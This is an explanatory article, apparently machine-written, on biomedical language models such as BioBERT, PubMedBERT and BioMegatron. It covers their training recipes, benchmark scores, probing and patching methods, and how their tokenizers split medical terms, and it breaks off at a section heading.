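# Interpretability of Language Models Pretrained on Biomedical Text

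## The models and the methods used to look inside them

Biomedical language models are neural networks trained on the text of medical and biological papers. The best known, BioBERT, PubMedBERT and BioMegatron, appeared between 2019 and 2021. All three follow the design of BERT, a model that Google researchers trained on Wikipedia and books in 2018. Their developers wanted to improve text-mining software, which finds the names of genes, drugs and diseases in the literature, extracts reported relations between them, and answers questions from abstracts.

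A language model pretrained on biomedical text consists of a hundred million or more learned numbers, called parameters or weights, none of which is labeled. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers encode. For example, they ask whether a model's internal vector for a drug name differs in some regular way from its vector for a disease name, and whether the model uses that difference to produce its output.

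### How a BERT-type model processes a sentence

BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which are either whole words or fragments. A word in the vocabulary becomes one token, and the software splits any other word into fragments that are in the vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PubMedBERT, compares the two models' vocabularies. BERT splits "clonidine", the name of a drug for high blood pressure, into "cl", "oni" and "dine", and "hypertension" into "hyper" and "tension", while PubMedBERT keeps both words whole. The sentence "clonidine can treat hypertension" therefore becomes seven tokens in BERT and four in PubMedBERT. Both models also add a marker at the start, whose final vector serves as a summary of the whole text, and a separator at the end.

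Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of BERT's two sizes. This first vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for each of the token, its position, and the text segment it belongs to, since BERT can take two texts as input at once (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). It doesn't yet reflect the surrounding words, so the fragment "dine" starts with the same token vector in a sentence about clonidine as in any other.

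Context comes in through a stack of twelve layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has twelve heads. A head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices, and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v for that token, each 64 numbers long. The weight that token i gives to token j is

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √64) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √64)

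where the sum runs over all tokens in the text. The weights for each token i are positive and add up to 1, and the head's output for that token is the average of all the values v under those weights. If "treat" gives "tension" a weight of 0.7 in some head, most of what that head passes on to "treat" comes from "tension". The feed-forward part then works on each token separately: it expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 768. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, so a token's vector accumulates information as it rises through the layers. The word "embedding" can refer to this vector at any layer, which is why studies of embeddings have to specify the layer.

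BERT's attention runs in both directions, so "clonidine" can draw on "hypertension" and vice versa. In GPT-type generative models, a token can draw only on the tokens to its left.

BERT learns from unlabelled text by filling gaps. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and trains the model to recover them. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a blank, swaps 10% for random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged, because blanks do not occur when people later use the model. Suppose the program blanks out "treat". The final vector at that position passes through an output layer that assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right one. The loss is 1.39 if "treat" gets a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if it gets 0.90. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss. No label marks clonidine as a drug,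 so whatever the model encodes about clonidine is there because it helped to fill gaps or was learned along with something that did.

The choice of which word pieces to hide affects what the model has to learn. If only the "tension" in "hypertension" is hidden, the remaining "hyper" makes it easy to predict. Whole-word masking, a later refinement that PubMedBERT adopted, hides all the pieces of a word together, so the model must rely on the rest of the sentence. Original BERT training also included a second task, predicting whether one sentence followed another in the source text.

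After this pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model by attaching a small output layer for a particular task and continuing to train on labelled examples, which changes all the weights. Alternatively, they can leave the model frozen and feed its embeddings to a separate classifier.

### Training recipes

The biomedical models keep this design almost unchanged but vary the training text, vocabulary, starting weights and size. Some use continued pretraining, which trains BERT's finished weights further on biomedical text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) used this method in *BioBERT* and kept BERT's vocabulary so that software built for BERT would still work. Other models are pretrained from scratch, starting from random weights and usually using a vocabulary drawn from the biomedical text. Gu and colleagues at Microsoft made PubMedBERT this way. Shin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) at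 NVIDIA tried both methods at several model sizes in *BioMegatron*. The biomedical text for all these models comes mainly from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical abstracts, and PubMed Central, its archive of full articles.

| Model | Starting weights | Training text | Source of vocabulary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Random | Wikipedia and books, 3.3 billion words | Wikipedia and books | 110 million (base) or 340 million (large) |
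| BioBERT (version 1.1) | BERT base | BERT's text, then PubMed abstracts, 4.5 billion words | BERT's | 110 million |
| PubMedBERT | Random | PubMed abstracts, about 3.2 billion words | PubMed abstracts | 110 million |
| BioMegatron | Random for the 800-million model and some 345-million ones; a general model for the rest | PubMed abstracts and some full articles, 6.1 billion words | BERT's, or PubMed for some 345-million models | 345 million, 800 million or 1.2 billion |

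SciBERT and the Bio-LM family are related models that often appear in the same literature. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained SciBERT from scratch, with its own vocabulary, on 1.14 million scientific papers, 82% of them biomedical and the rest from computer science. In *Pretrained Language Models for Biomedical and Clinical Tasks*, Lewis, Ott and colleagues (2020) trained the Bio-LM models on PubMed text and hospital notes, using the design of RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT. The best versions also use a biomedical vocabulary.

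### What the developers measured

The developers evaluated their models by fine-tuning them on text-mining tasks. The most common task is named entity recognition, in which the model must mark the exact boundaries of each mention of a named thing, and often its type. In the example sentence, it should mark "clonidine" as a drug and "hypertension" as a disease. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked mentions that are correct) and recall (the share of true mentions that the model finds). In relation extraction, the model identifies the relation that a sentence expresses between two given entities.

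In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "clonidine can treat hypertension" entails "hypertension has a drug treatment", contradicts "no drug treats hypertension", and neither entails nor contradicts "the patient takes clonidine". The standard medical test is MedNLI, whose premises come from hospital notes. *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Peng, Yan and Lu, 2019) included MedNLI in an early benchmark, where BioBERT classified 80.5% of the pairs correctly.

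The firmest result is that pretraining on biomedical text helps. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and BioBERT in the same way, and BioBERT scored higher on all nine of their entity datasets, including 89.71 to 85.63 on disease names in one corpus and 84.72 to 81.79 on gene names in another. Results on relation extraction were less uniform. BioBERT scored nearly three points higher than BERT on ChemProt, a set of chemical–protein relations, but version 1.1 scored almost five points lower on a gene–disease set with only 355 examples. A separate experiment varied the amount of PubMed text used in pretraining. A billion words already worked well, and entity scores mostly kept rising up to the full 4.5 billion.

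Gu and colleagues argue against starting from BERT. Borrowing from another domain helps when text in the target domain is scarce and the two domains are similar, they write, and biomedicine meets neither condition. PubMed holds over thirty million abstracts, gains more than a million a year, and reads very little like news or novels. A model that continues from BERT also keeps BERT's vocabulary, which lacks many common medical terms. Its final weights depend partly on its starting weights, so further training may never quite undo a poor start.

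To test this, Gu and colleagues assembled BLURB, a benchmark of thirteen datasets that averages scores over six types of task. BERT scored 76.11, BioBERT 80.34 and PubMedBERT 81.16. Moving from general to biomedical text thus added about four points, and moving from BioBERT's recipe to PubMedBERT's added 0.82. The second gain is fragile, because 0.46 points of it come from sentence similarity, which makes up a sixth of the BLURB score but is measured on only 20 pairs of sentences from a single dataset. The gain also depends on whole-word masking, since PubMedBERT trained without it scored 79.62, which is below BioBERT.

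Gu and colleagues' better experiment gave two models the same PubMed vocabulary and the same total computation. The model trained on general text and then on PubMed scored 80.03, while PubMedBERT, trained only on PubMed, scored 81.16. A PubMed-only model given half the computation still scored 80.23, so the general stage seems not to have helped. But the 1.13-point gap comes entirely from question answering and sentence similarity, where the test sets have 500, 140 and 20 items. Across the other four types of task, gains and losses cancel out. Gu and colleagues averaged ten training runs on each of the small datasets, which reduces chance variation from training but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few test items.

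Other evidence also suggests that the difference between training from scratch on biomedical text and continuing from a general model is small. Shin and colleagues took a general model with 1.2 billion parameters and trained it further on PubMed. Its F1 on chemical names was 63.2 after 1,000 steps and 92.1 after 400,000. They concluded that a model that starts from general pretraining can catch up if the further training lasts long enough, apart from the effect of vocabulary on entity recognition. Lewis and colleagues tested base-sized models on eighteen tasks, and one trained from scratch with a biomedical vocabulary scored 84.7, compared with 84.2 for one that continued from RoBERTa. He, Frei and Schmitt (2026), in *The Word and the Way*, compared the two approaches in German and found that training from scratch suited highly specialised clinical texts, while continued pretraining suited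 more commonly written medical prose.

A model's starting point also affects interpretability, which these scores do not measure. BioBERT starts from BERT's weights and uses the same vocabulary, so a researcher can compare the two models token by token and attribute the differences to the biomedical text. PubMedBERT starts from random weights, so the 768 numbers in its vectors have no built-in correspondence to BERT's.

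Pretraining on more text did not reliably improve performance, at least when the text was of the wrong kind. RoBERTa learned from 160 gigabytes of web text, ten times as much text as BERT, but scored only 76.46 on BLURB. Adding full articles to PubMedBERT's training text increased it from 3.2 to 16.8 billion words and lowered the model's score slightly, to 81.01; with 60% more training, the score rose to 81.50. The benefit of matching text to task is clearer for hospital notes, which raised the average on clinical tasks by 1.5 to 1.7 points in the ablations of Lewis and colleagues but barely changed results on tasks that use PubMed text.

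Increasing model size helped biomedical models much less than it had helped general ones. Shin and colleagues found that the best 345-million-parameter BioMegatron reached an F1 of 77.0 on ChemProt, against 74.3 for the 800-million-parameter model and 72.9 for the largest. On chemical names, the three models scored 92.9, 92.1 and 91.3, in the same order, while PubMedBERT, a third of the size of the smallest BioMegatron, scored 92.6. They concluded that vocabulary matters more than size for tasks of this kind. However, the comparison does not isolate size, because the best small models had vocabularies drawn from PubMed while the two larger ones used BERT's, and the largest also started from a general model.

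Question answering gives a fairer test, because the 345-million-parameter and 800-million-parameter models shared a vocabulary and were both trained from scratch. The smaller model scored 52.5 and the larger 50.4 on mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer. But when Shin and colleagues skipped a preliminary round of fine-tuning on general questions, the larger model did better, scoring 45.1 against 39.8. Other comparisons of model size are also mixed. The large version of Bio-LM scored about a point higher than the smaller one (85.8 against 84.7), while Peng and colleagues' average score fell from 82.3 to 79.2 when they moved from a base to a large BERT trained on abstracts and hospital notes.

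Newer models have passed these on average. Sounack, Davis and Durieux (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, continued the training of ModernBERT, a redesigned BERT, on 53.5 billion tokens of biomedical and clinical text. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, tested that model, PubMedBERT and their own ModernBERT-bio on eleven English tasks. The first two tied at an average of 77.0, and the base version of ModernBERT-bio reached 78.0. Much of the newer models' advantage is on long clinical documents, because they can process 8,192 tokens at a time and PubMedBERT only 512. PubMedBERT still beat the base ModernBERT-bio at finding disease names in short texts, by 82.1 to 80.1. Both newer models were made by continued pretraining, as BioBERT was, but their results don't clearly favor that approach, because ModernBERT's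 general training text probably already contained biomedical papers. PubMedBERT also remains in use. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review screening* (2026) takes its article vectors from a model derived from it.

### Why a better score does not reveal a representation

PubMedBERT's better scores at finding drug names don't establish that it represents drugs better, partly because fine-tuning changes the weights. The scores measure the model after task training, which can make up for weaknesses in its pretrained representations. When Beltagy and colleagues froze both models and trained a separate network on top, SciBERT averaged 76.01 across their tasks and BERT averaged 73.58. Fine-tuned BERT averaged 77.16, so comparing only that score with frozen SciBERT's could lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that BERT had the better representation of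 science.

The format of the input can change a score more than any pretraining recipe. Developers often replace the entities in a relation task with generic tags, so the example sentence would reach the model as "DRUG can treat DISEASE". Gu and colleagues tested the same pretrained PubMedBERT with tags and with the real names left in, basing the decision on the start-marker vector both times. It scored 77.24 on ChemProt and 82.36 on a set of drug–drug interactions with tags, but only 50.52 and 37.00 with the names. They attribute the lower scores to the plain text not showing which two entities the question concerns. In the standard, high-scoring set-up, the names never enter the model, so the score cannot measure what the model encodes about clonidine or any other drug.

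### Probes, prompts, attention and interventions

To study a model's representations directly rather than through its task score, researchers most often use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the frozen model's embeddings. To test whether a model separates drugs from diseases, a researcher runs many sentences through it, collects the vectors for the entity names at some layer, trains the probe on some of them with the correct types as labels, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The simplest probe is linear and computes the probability of each type as softmax(Ah + b), where h is the entity's vector, A is a matrix, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts A and b and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

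High accuracy is ambiguous. Perhaps the embeddings really do sort drugs from diseases, or perhaps the probe has memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell. In a control task each word receives a random label, drawn once and then fixed, so that "clonidine" might count as a gene wherever it appears. Since the labels follow no rule, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

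selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Suppose a probe for entity types scores 0.90 on the real labels, and the same kind of probe scores 0.40 on random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 0.50, so memorization can't explain most of its success. A more flexible probe might score 0.92 on the real labels and 0.88 on random ones. Its selectivity would be only 0.04, so it would give almost no evidence about the embeddings despite its higher score on the real labels.

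Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, for parts of speech. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on random control labels, and the difference of 26.0 points is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real labels but also 92.8% on the control labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer.

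*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still defines the measure in the same terms. However, a control has to match the shortcut a probe could take, and memorising words is only one such shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies internal states whose usefulness depends on their position in a chain of reasoning. A probe could score well there by detecting position alone, so the control assigns random labels by position instead of by word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes a theoretical assumption behind control tasks, that random labels leave nothing in the representation for a probe to find.

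Cloze prompts reuse the fill-in-the-blank task on which BERT was trained, so they need no extra classifier. A researcher writes "clonidine can treat ____" and checks which words the model ranks highest. If "hypertension" ranks near the top, the model may have stored the fact, but it may also rank common disease names highly for any drug.

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to obtain, since the model computes them anyway. Gu and colleagues plotted them to illustrate why PubMedBERT recognised a gene name that BioBERT had missed. A large weight does not prove a large influence, because the value it multiplies may be small. Karimi and Rezaeian (2026), in *Explainability in transformer-based models*, warn that the weights alone may not faithfully represent how a model reaches its output.

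None of these methods establishes that the model uses the information they detect. To test that, a researcher has to change something inside the model and observe the output. Activation patching does this by copying a vector from one run of the model into another. For example, one could run PubMedBERT on "clonidine can treat" plus a blank, and again with "insulin" as the drug, then copy the vector at the drug's position in some middle layer from the insulin run into the clonidine run. If "diabetes" becomes more probable and "hypertension" less so, the prediction depends on information about the drug in that vector. If the probabilities don't change, the model may hold the information elsewhere, or hold it without using it for this prediction.

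Researchers can also intervene during training. Touchent and de la Clergerie took a general French model already trained to fill in missing words and continued its training on biomedical text. Training it on next-word prediction, then briefly on filling in missing words again, gave it an average F1 of 61.6, compared with 58.9 for a model that filled in missing words throughout. A layer-by-layer comparison of embeddings showed that next-word prediction had changed the lowest eight of the 22 layers far more than a different random seed would. To test whether these changes caused the gain, they repeated the training with those eight layers frozen during next-word prediction, and the gain disappeared. It remained when they froze the middle layers instead.

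## How biomedical words are split into tokens

The tokenizer splits text into tokens using a vocabulary that developers fix before pretraining. When it splits a drug name into four tokens, the model has to combine four vectors, none of which is specific to that drug. Vocabularies differ greatly in how often they split names this way, but researchers have found it hard to show that the splitting harms the models.

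### Building the vocabulary

BERT's tokenizer uses a method called WordPiece. Google never released the code that builds the vocabulary, so Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, a lesson from a company that distributes many language models, presents its account as a best guess. The program starts by breaking every word in a large body of text into single characters, which form the first version of the vocabulary. It then gives each pair of adjacent pieces, a and b, a score:

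score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

The program joins the highest-scoring pair into a new piece, adds that piece to the vocabulary, recounts, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

The lesson's example is a text of 36 words: "hug" ten times, "pug" five, "pun" twelve, "bun" four and "hugs" five. The most common pair is "ug", which occurs 20 times. Since "u" occurs 36 times and "g" 20 times, the pair's score is 20 / (36 × 20), or about 0.028. The pair "gs" occurs only five times, but every "s" in the text is part of it, so its score is higher, at 5 / (20 × 5), or 0.05, and "gs" becomes the first new piece. Byte-pair encoding, a related method common in GPT-type models, joins the most frequent pair and would have started with "ug". Dividing by the separate counts favors pieces that occur together more often than their individual frequencies would suggest.

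The resulting vocabulary depends on the text used for the counts and the number of tokens allowed, not on what words mean. PubMedBERT's vocabulary has 28,895 tokens, slightly fewer than BERT's, but its counts come from PubMed abstracts. It therefore includes medical words in place of some of the words from Wikipedia and novels in BERT's vocabulary.

### Cutting a word from left to right

Once the vocabulary is built, the tokenizer does not use the scores. As *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes, BERT's tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts it off, and repeats this with what remains. The vocabulary keeps pieces that start a word separate from pieces that continue one. If any remainder matches nothing, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token, but this seldom happens because BERT's vocabulary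 contains single letters.

"Nephrectomy", the surgical removal of a kidney, shows how the rule works. BERT's vocabulary contains neither the whole word nor "nephr". The longest entry that matches the start of the word is "ne", so the tokenizer takes that first, then splits the remaining "phrectomy" into "ph", "re", "ct" and "omy". *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su, 2023) compares such splits with the ones a medical student would make. The meaningful split is "nephr" (kidney) and "ectomy" (removal), and BERT's five tokens preserve neither part. PubMedBERT's vocabulary contains the whole word, so its tokenizer keeps it as one token.

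"Nephrocalcinosis", a build-up of calcium in the kidneys, is rarer, and both tokenizers split it:

| Word | Meaningful parts | BERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| nephrectomy | nephr-ectomy | ne-ph-re-ct-omy | nephrectomy |
| nephrocalcinosis | nephr-o-calcin-osis | ne-ph-ro-cal-cino-sis | nephr-ocalcin-osis |

PubMedBERT's tokenizer separates the kidney root in "nephrocalcinosis" but then takes "ocalcin", the longest match, which attaches the linking vowel to the root for calcium. It doesn't check whether a shorter piece would divide the word better. The vocabulary also keeps common words such as "nephrectomy" whole. "Nephrectomy" therefore shares no token with "nephrocalcinosis", and the model has to learn from context that both concern the kidney.

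BioBERT uses BERT's vocabulary, so it splits words the same way. "Tamoxifen", a breast cancer drug, becomes "Tam", "ox", "ife" and "n", which leaves researchers without a single vector for the drug. Wysocki, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers and the Representation of Biomedical Background Knowledge*, averaged the four vectors to get one they could probe. Splitting gene names causes similar problems. *CancerBERT* (2021) gives the example of HER2, a gene important in breast cancer, which BERT's tokenizer splits into "HER" and "2". In versions of BERT that ignore capitals, "HER" is the same token as the pronoun "her".

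### BERT's vocabulary against vocabularies from PubMed

Gu and colleagues list 17 common biomedical terms. PubMedBERT's vocabulary contains all of them, SciBERT's contains ten and BERT's contains six. They chose the terms to illustrate the difference, so these proportions are a poor estimate of how much biomedical language each vocabulary covers. BERT breaks "acetyltransferase", a type of enzyme, into seven pieces ("ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e"), while SciBERT breaks it into "acetyl" and "transferase", as a chemist would.

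Counts over whole datasets give better evidence. Shin and colleagues counted the tokens per word in the names that annotators had marked in one corpus. Chemical names averaged 3.01 tokens per word with BERT's vocabulary and 1.65 with PubMedBERT's, while disease names averaged 2.42 and 1.24. With the larger vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that they built from PubMed for BioMegatron, the averages were 1.48 for chemicals and 1.12 for diseases. Fewer tokens per word also make the input shorter. With their PubMed vocabulary, Gu and colleagues' average input fell from 106 tokens to 76 in drug-interaction data and from 702 to 541 in BioASQ, a question-answering set. Their models accept at most 512 tokens, so the choice of tokenizer affects how much of a text they process.

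The effect on task scores is much less clear. PubMedBERT scored 1.20 points higher on the BLURB benchmark than a model with BERT's vocabulary. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence for the PubMed vocabulary, but the other model also differed in that its pretraining continued from BERT's weights. Little of the gap comes from biomedical names, since PubMedBERT averaged 86.08 on the five entity datasets and the other model averaged 85.96. About 0.93 points of the gap come from BioASQ, which has a small test set. When Gu and colleagues used ordinary masking instead of whole-word masking, the model with BERT's vocabulary did better on all five entity datasets, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

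A closer test of the vocabulary compares BioBERT with Gu and colleagues' model that, like BioBERT, was trained on general text first, but used the PubMed vocabulary. BioBERT scored 0.31 points higher overall. The model with the PubMed vocabulary scored higher on four of the five entity datasets and all three relation datasets, but five points lower on question answering. The two models also differ in that BioBERT distinguishes capital letters and the other does not. BioBERT also scored 1.18 points higher than a model that Gu and colleagues trained by a similar method, with BioBERT's vocabulary and ordinary masking, so differences of about a point can arise on this benchmark even when the vocabulary stays the same.

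Only two of the models in Shin and colleagues' entity-recognition results differ in vocabulary alone. Both are 345-million-parameter BioMegatrons, one with a PubMed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and the other with 50,000. The larger vocabulary splits words less often, but its model scored slightly lower on chemical names (92.5 against 92.9), higher on disease names in the same corpus (88.5 against 87.0), and about the same on another disease set (87.0 against 87.1). An 800-million-parameter model with BERT's vocabulary beat both on that last set, with 87.8. On question answering, the biomedical vocabularies did much worse than BERT's. Shin and colleagues suggest this may be because they were poorly suited to the preliminary round of general questions.

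### The BioVocabBERT experiment

All these vocabularies are built from frequency counts. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested whether a model learns medical terms better when its tokens are meaningful word parts. Physicians and scientists coined many of these terms from Greek and Latin parts, so someone who knows "nephr" and "ectomy" can understand "nephrectomy" on first seeing it. A model whose tokens matched those parts might do the same with rare words.

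To measure how far existing tokenizers were from this, they used a collection of more than half a million English words divided into meaningful parts, compiled partly by hand for a 2022 competition. They kept the words that also occur often in UMLS, a database of biomedical concepts, and scored each tokenizer by its F1 on the parts. For example, if the correct division is "nephr-o-calcin-osis", PubMedBERT's "nephr-ocalcin-osis" gets two of its three pieces right and finds two of the four parts, for a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.57. BERT splits the word into six pieces, none of which match a correct part, so its F1 is zero.

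On the biomedical words, BERT's tokenizer scored 16.2 and PubMedBERT's scored 19.2. These scores make the tokenizers look worse than they are, because a word kept whole counts as a failure. PubMedBERT, for example, gets no credit for keeping "nephrectomy" whole. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also examined 50 poor results. Besides words kept whole, they found roots missing from the vocabulary ("onc-oneu-ral", where "onco" means cancer), splits in the middle of a root ("neuroprot-ectant", which breaks up "protect"), and linking vowels on the wrong side of a split ("bronch-olith").

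They then built a better tokenizer, starting with CANINE, a language model that reads single characters. They fine-tuned it to mark each letter as the beginning or the inside of a word part. It scored 74.1, but it could not serve as the tokenizer because it can produce pieces that a language model has never seen. Instead, they ran it over every word in UMLS, which gave about 250,000 different pieces, and discarded those that occurred only once. They added BERT's vocabulary to the remaining 55,580 so that the tokenizer would still handle ordinary English words well, which brought the total to 80,181 tokens. With this vocabulary and BERT's usual left-to-right rule, the new tokenizer scored 48.5, well below CANINE but two and a half times PubMedBERT's score.

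Finally, they pretrained a replica of PubMedBERT with its original vocabulary and a second model, BioVocabBERT, with the new one. Both models trained from scratch on the same 25 gigabytes of text for the same number of steps, with masked-word prediction as the only task. Apart from how they split words, the models differ only in vocabulary size, with BioVocabBERT's being almost three times as large.

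They tested both models on entity recognition, with the full training sets and with only 500 examples. They also tested entity linking, which means matching a mention in a text to the right entry in a database. They did not train the models for linking, so a match was correct only if the mention's vector was closest to the correct entry's vector. The table lists the replica's score first and BioVocabBERT's second.

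| Dataset | Entity recognition (F1), all examples | Entity recognition (F1), 500 examples | Entity linking, % correct at first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI, diseases | 87.1 / 86.7 | 77.2 / 77.7 | 88.5 / 87.6 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 84.7 / 85.2 | 79.0 / 79.3 | 91.7 / 91.0 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 93.0 / 93.4 | 91.7 / 92.1 | 95.3 / 95.4 |
| BC2GM, genes | 83.4 / 83.5 | 69.5 / 71.5 | not tested |
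| JNLPBA, gene-related names | 78.2 / 78.9 | 75.6 / 76.3 | not tested |
| MedMentions, mixed | not tested | not tested | 44.9 / 45.4 |

With full training, many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs of the same model. With 500 examples, BioVocabBERT was ahead on all five sets, by 0.8 points on average, and with 1,000 examples its average lead was 0.4. This pattern is consistent with a better vocabulary giving a small initial advantage that fine-tuning then removes, but the leads are small, and only the gain on gene names in BC2GM reaches two points. In entity linking, neither model had a consistent advantage.

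Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues next tested whether the results depended on word frequency. They grouped words by how often they occurred in the pretraining text, took 10,000 occurrences from each frequency band, hid the word and checked whether each model could restore it. BioVocabBERT did better than PubMedBERT on words with 500 to 5,000 occurrences and worse on the most frequent ones. Many very frequent words are single tokens in PubMedBERT's vocabulary, which probably makes PubMedBERT predict them too often, even where a less common word is correct. The two models were about equal on rarer words. This is the study's most informative result, because meaningful pieces should have helped most with rare words.

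The replica of PubMedBERT was tested on badly split words by finding each word's nearest neighbors in two kinds of embedding. The first is the average of the initial vectors of the word's pieces, and the second is the final vector of the start marker, which can draw on the whole word. PubMedBERT's tokenizer splits "epicarditis", an inflammation of the heart's outer layer, into "epic-ardi-tis". With the initial vectors, its five nearest neighbors include "epicardiectomy", an operation, and "epicardium", the tissue itself, both of which start with the same two pieces. With the final vector, all five are inflammations of the heart or its lining, including "perimyocarditis", which the tokenizer splits quite differently. For "postinfectional" ("postin-fection-al"), the neighbors include "postinjection" and "postinfusion" with the initial vectors, but are all about infection with the final vector.

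### Repair by the model, or tests too coarse to show harm

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the rest of the network compensates for poorly split words. Lee and colleagues had made a similar argument for keeping BERT's vocabulary in BioBERT, saying that its pieces could still represent new words and adapt to biomedical use. The nearest-neighbor lists support this view, but they cover only seven words, and the compensation is sometimes partial. For example, the final neighbors of "neurogastrointestinal" include "nasopancreatic", which concerns the nose and the pancreas. The two sets of vectors also differ in source as well as depth, because one averages the word's own pieces and the other comes from the start marker. Comparing the same pieces layer by layer would show more directly at which layer the model combines them into the word's meaning.

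A separate experiment supports the idea that pretraining compensates for badly split words. Warr, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Specialised or Generic?*, trained small generative models to write the conclusion of a radiology report from its findings. They compared GPT-2's general tokenizer with one built from PubMed and one built from the reports. The general tokenizer splits "bronchovasculature" into seven pieces, while the PubMed tokenizer splits it into "broncho" and "vasculature". Without pretraining, the general tokenizer did worst on nearly every measure. On chest CT reports, for example, its conclusions named the right diseases with an average F1 of 0.40, against 0.48 for the report-based tokenizer. After pretraining on PubMed abstracts, the scores were 0.57 and 0.56. Whole-body cancer scans showed a similar recovery on most measures. On chest X-rays, however, the gap hardly changed,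 with scores of 0.40 and 0.51 before pretraining and 0.42 and 0.52 after it. Warr and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model how fragments belong together, but this doesn't explain the X-ray result. The tokenizers also differed in vocabulary size, and the models in batch size, so the way words were split may not account for all of the original gap.

Poor splitting may do harm that the tests missed, partly because of the words they used. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that their entity datasets lean towards frequent terms. Shin and colleagues found that PubMedBERT's vocabulary needs only 1.24 tokens per word in disease names, so most of those words stay whole and the model has little to correct. BioVocabBERT was therefore compared with a vocabulary that already handled most of the test material well. Its own segmentation was also far from ideal, scoring 48.5 compared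 with CANINE's 74.1. The experiment has little bearing on BioBERT, which needs about three tokens per word in chemical names.

However, the tests were sensitive to other changes in pretraining. The replica of PubMedBERT linked 88.5% of disease mentions in the NCBI set correctly, while an earlier study had reported 77.8% for the original. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute the gain to leaving out the task of predicting whether one sentence follows another. If that change can raise the score by ten points and a much better tokenizer changes it by less than one, the tokenizer probably matters little for terms like these.

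Models that don't split words provide evidence that the harm from splitting isn't completely repaired. CharacterBERT builds one vector for each word from its letters. *An Information Extraction Study* (2023) compared a medical version of CharacterBERT with a clinical descendant of BioBERT trained on almost identical data, and found that CharacterBERT's representations gave significantly better results. The study also found that combining the pieces of each word into one vector helped the BERT-type models where entities were likely to be split. The two models it compared also differ in architecture and starting weights, so the study can't measure the harm from splitting alone.

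Fragments can help a model recognize misspelled drug names. *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* describes a death record with a misspelling of "flualprazolam", a benzodiazepine sedative. The clinical model BioClinicalBERT received it as "flu-ap-raz-ola-m" and still gave the benzodiazepine class a probability of 0.58, although the human label did not include that class. A vocabulary of whole drug names would have had no entry for the misspelling.

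These results favor repair for common terms, at least after pretraining on enough biomedical text. For rare terms, the only direct evidence is the masked-word test, which compares two vocabularies that both came from biomedical sources. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that evaluations should explicitly cover rare words and specialist terms, such as "pheochromocytoma", a rare tumor. Languages other than English may also be a harder test. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that tokenizers split Arabic medical text into more pieces than English, and that accuracy fell more sharply in Arabic as tasks became harder. It suggests that the extra splitting is a plausible cause, but a model that has learned less from Arabic text could show the same decline.

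Developers have continued to build medical vocabularies. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a large medical model, combines a general and a medical tokenizer into a vocabulary of 133,120 tokens, and cites Shin and colleagues among its reasons. *Medical knowledge representation enhancement in large language models through clinical tokens optimization* added medical tokens to the vocabulary of LLaMA2, a general model from Meta, and reports better results on medical tasks after fine-tuning. Medical vocabularies are appealing partly because they shorten inputs, which saves memory and leaves room for more text. A larger vocabulary offsets some of that saving, because every token needs its own vector. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which built a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens for a French medical model, notes that this made the model's embedding layer larger.

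## What BioBERT's fixed embeddings add to BERT's

Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Biomedical Embeddings from Language Models*, compared vectors from frozen BioBERT and BERT models to see what the further training on biomedical text had added. They found that BioBERT's vectors were considerably better than BERT's for identifying gene names. The evidence that the vectors also capture how a drug relates to a disease is much weaker.

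### A probe that cannot read context

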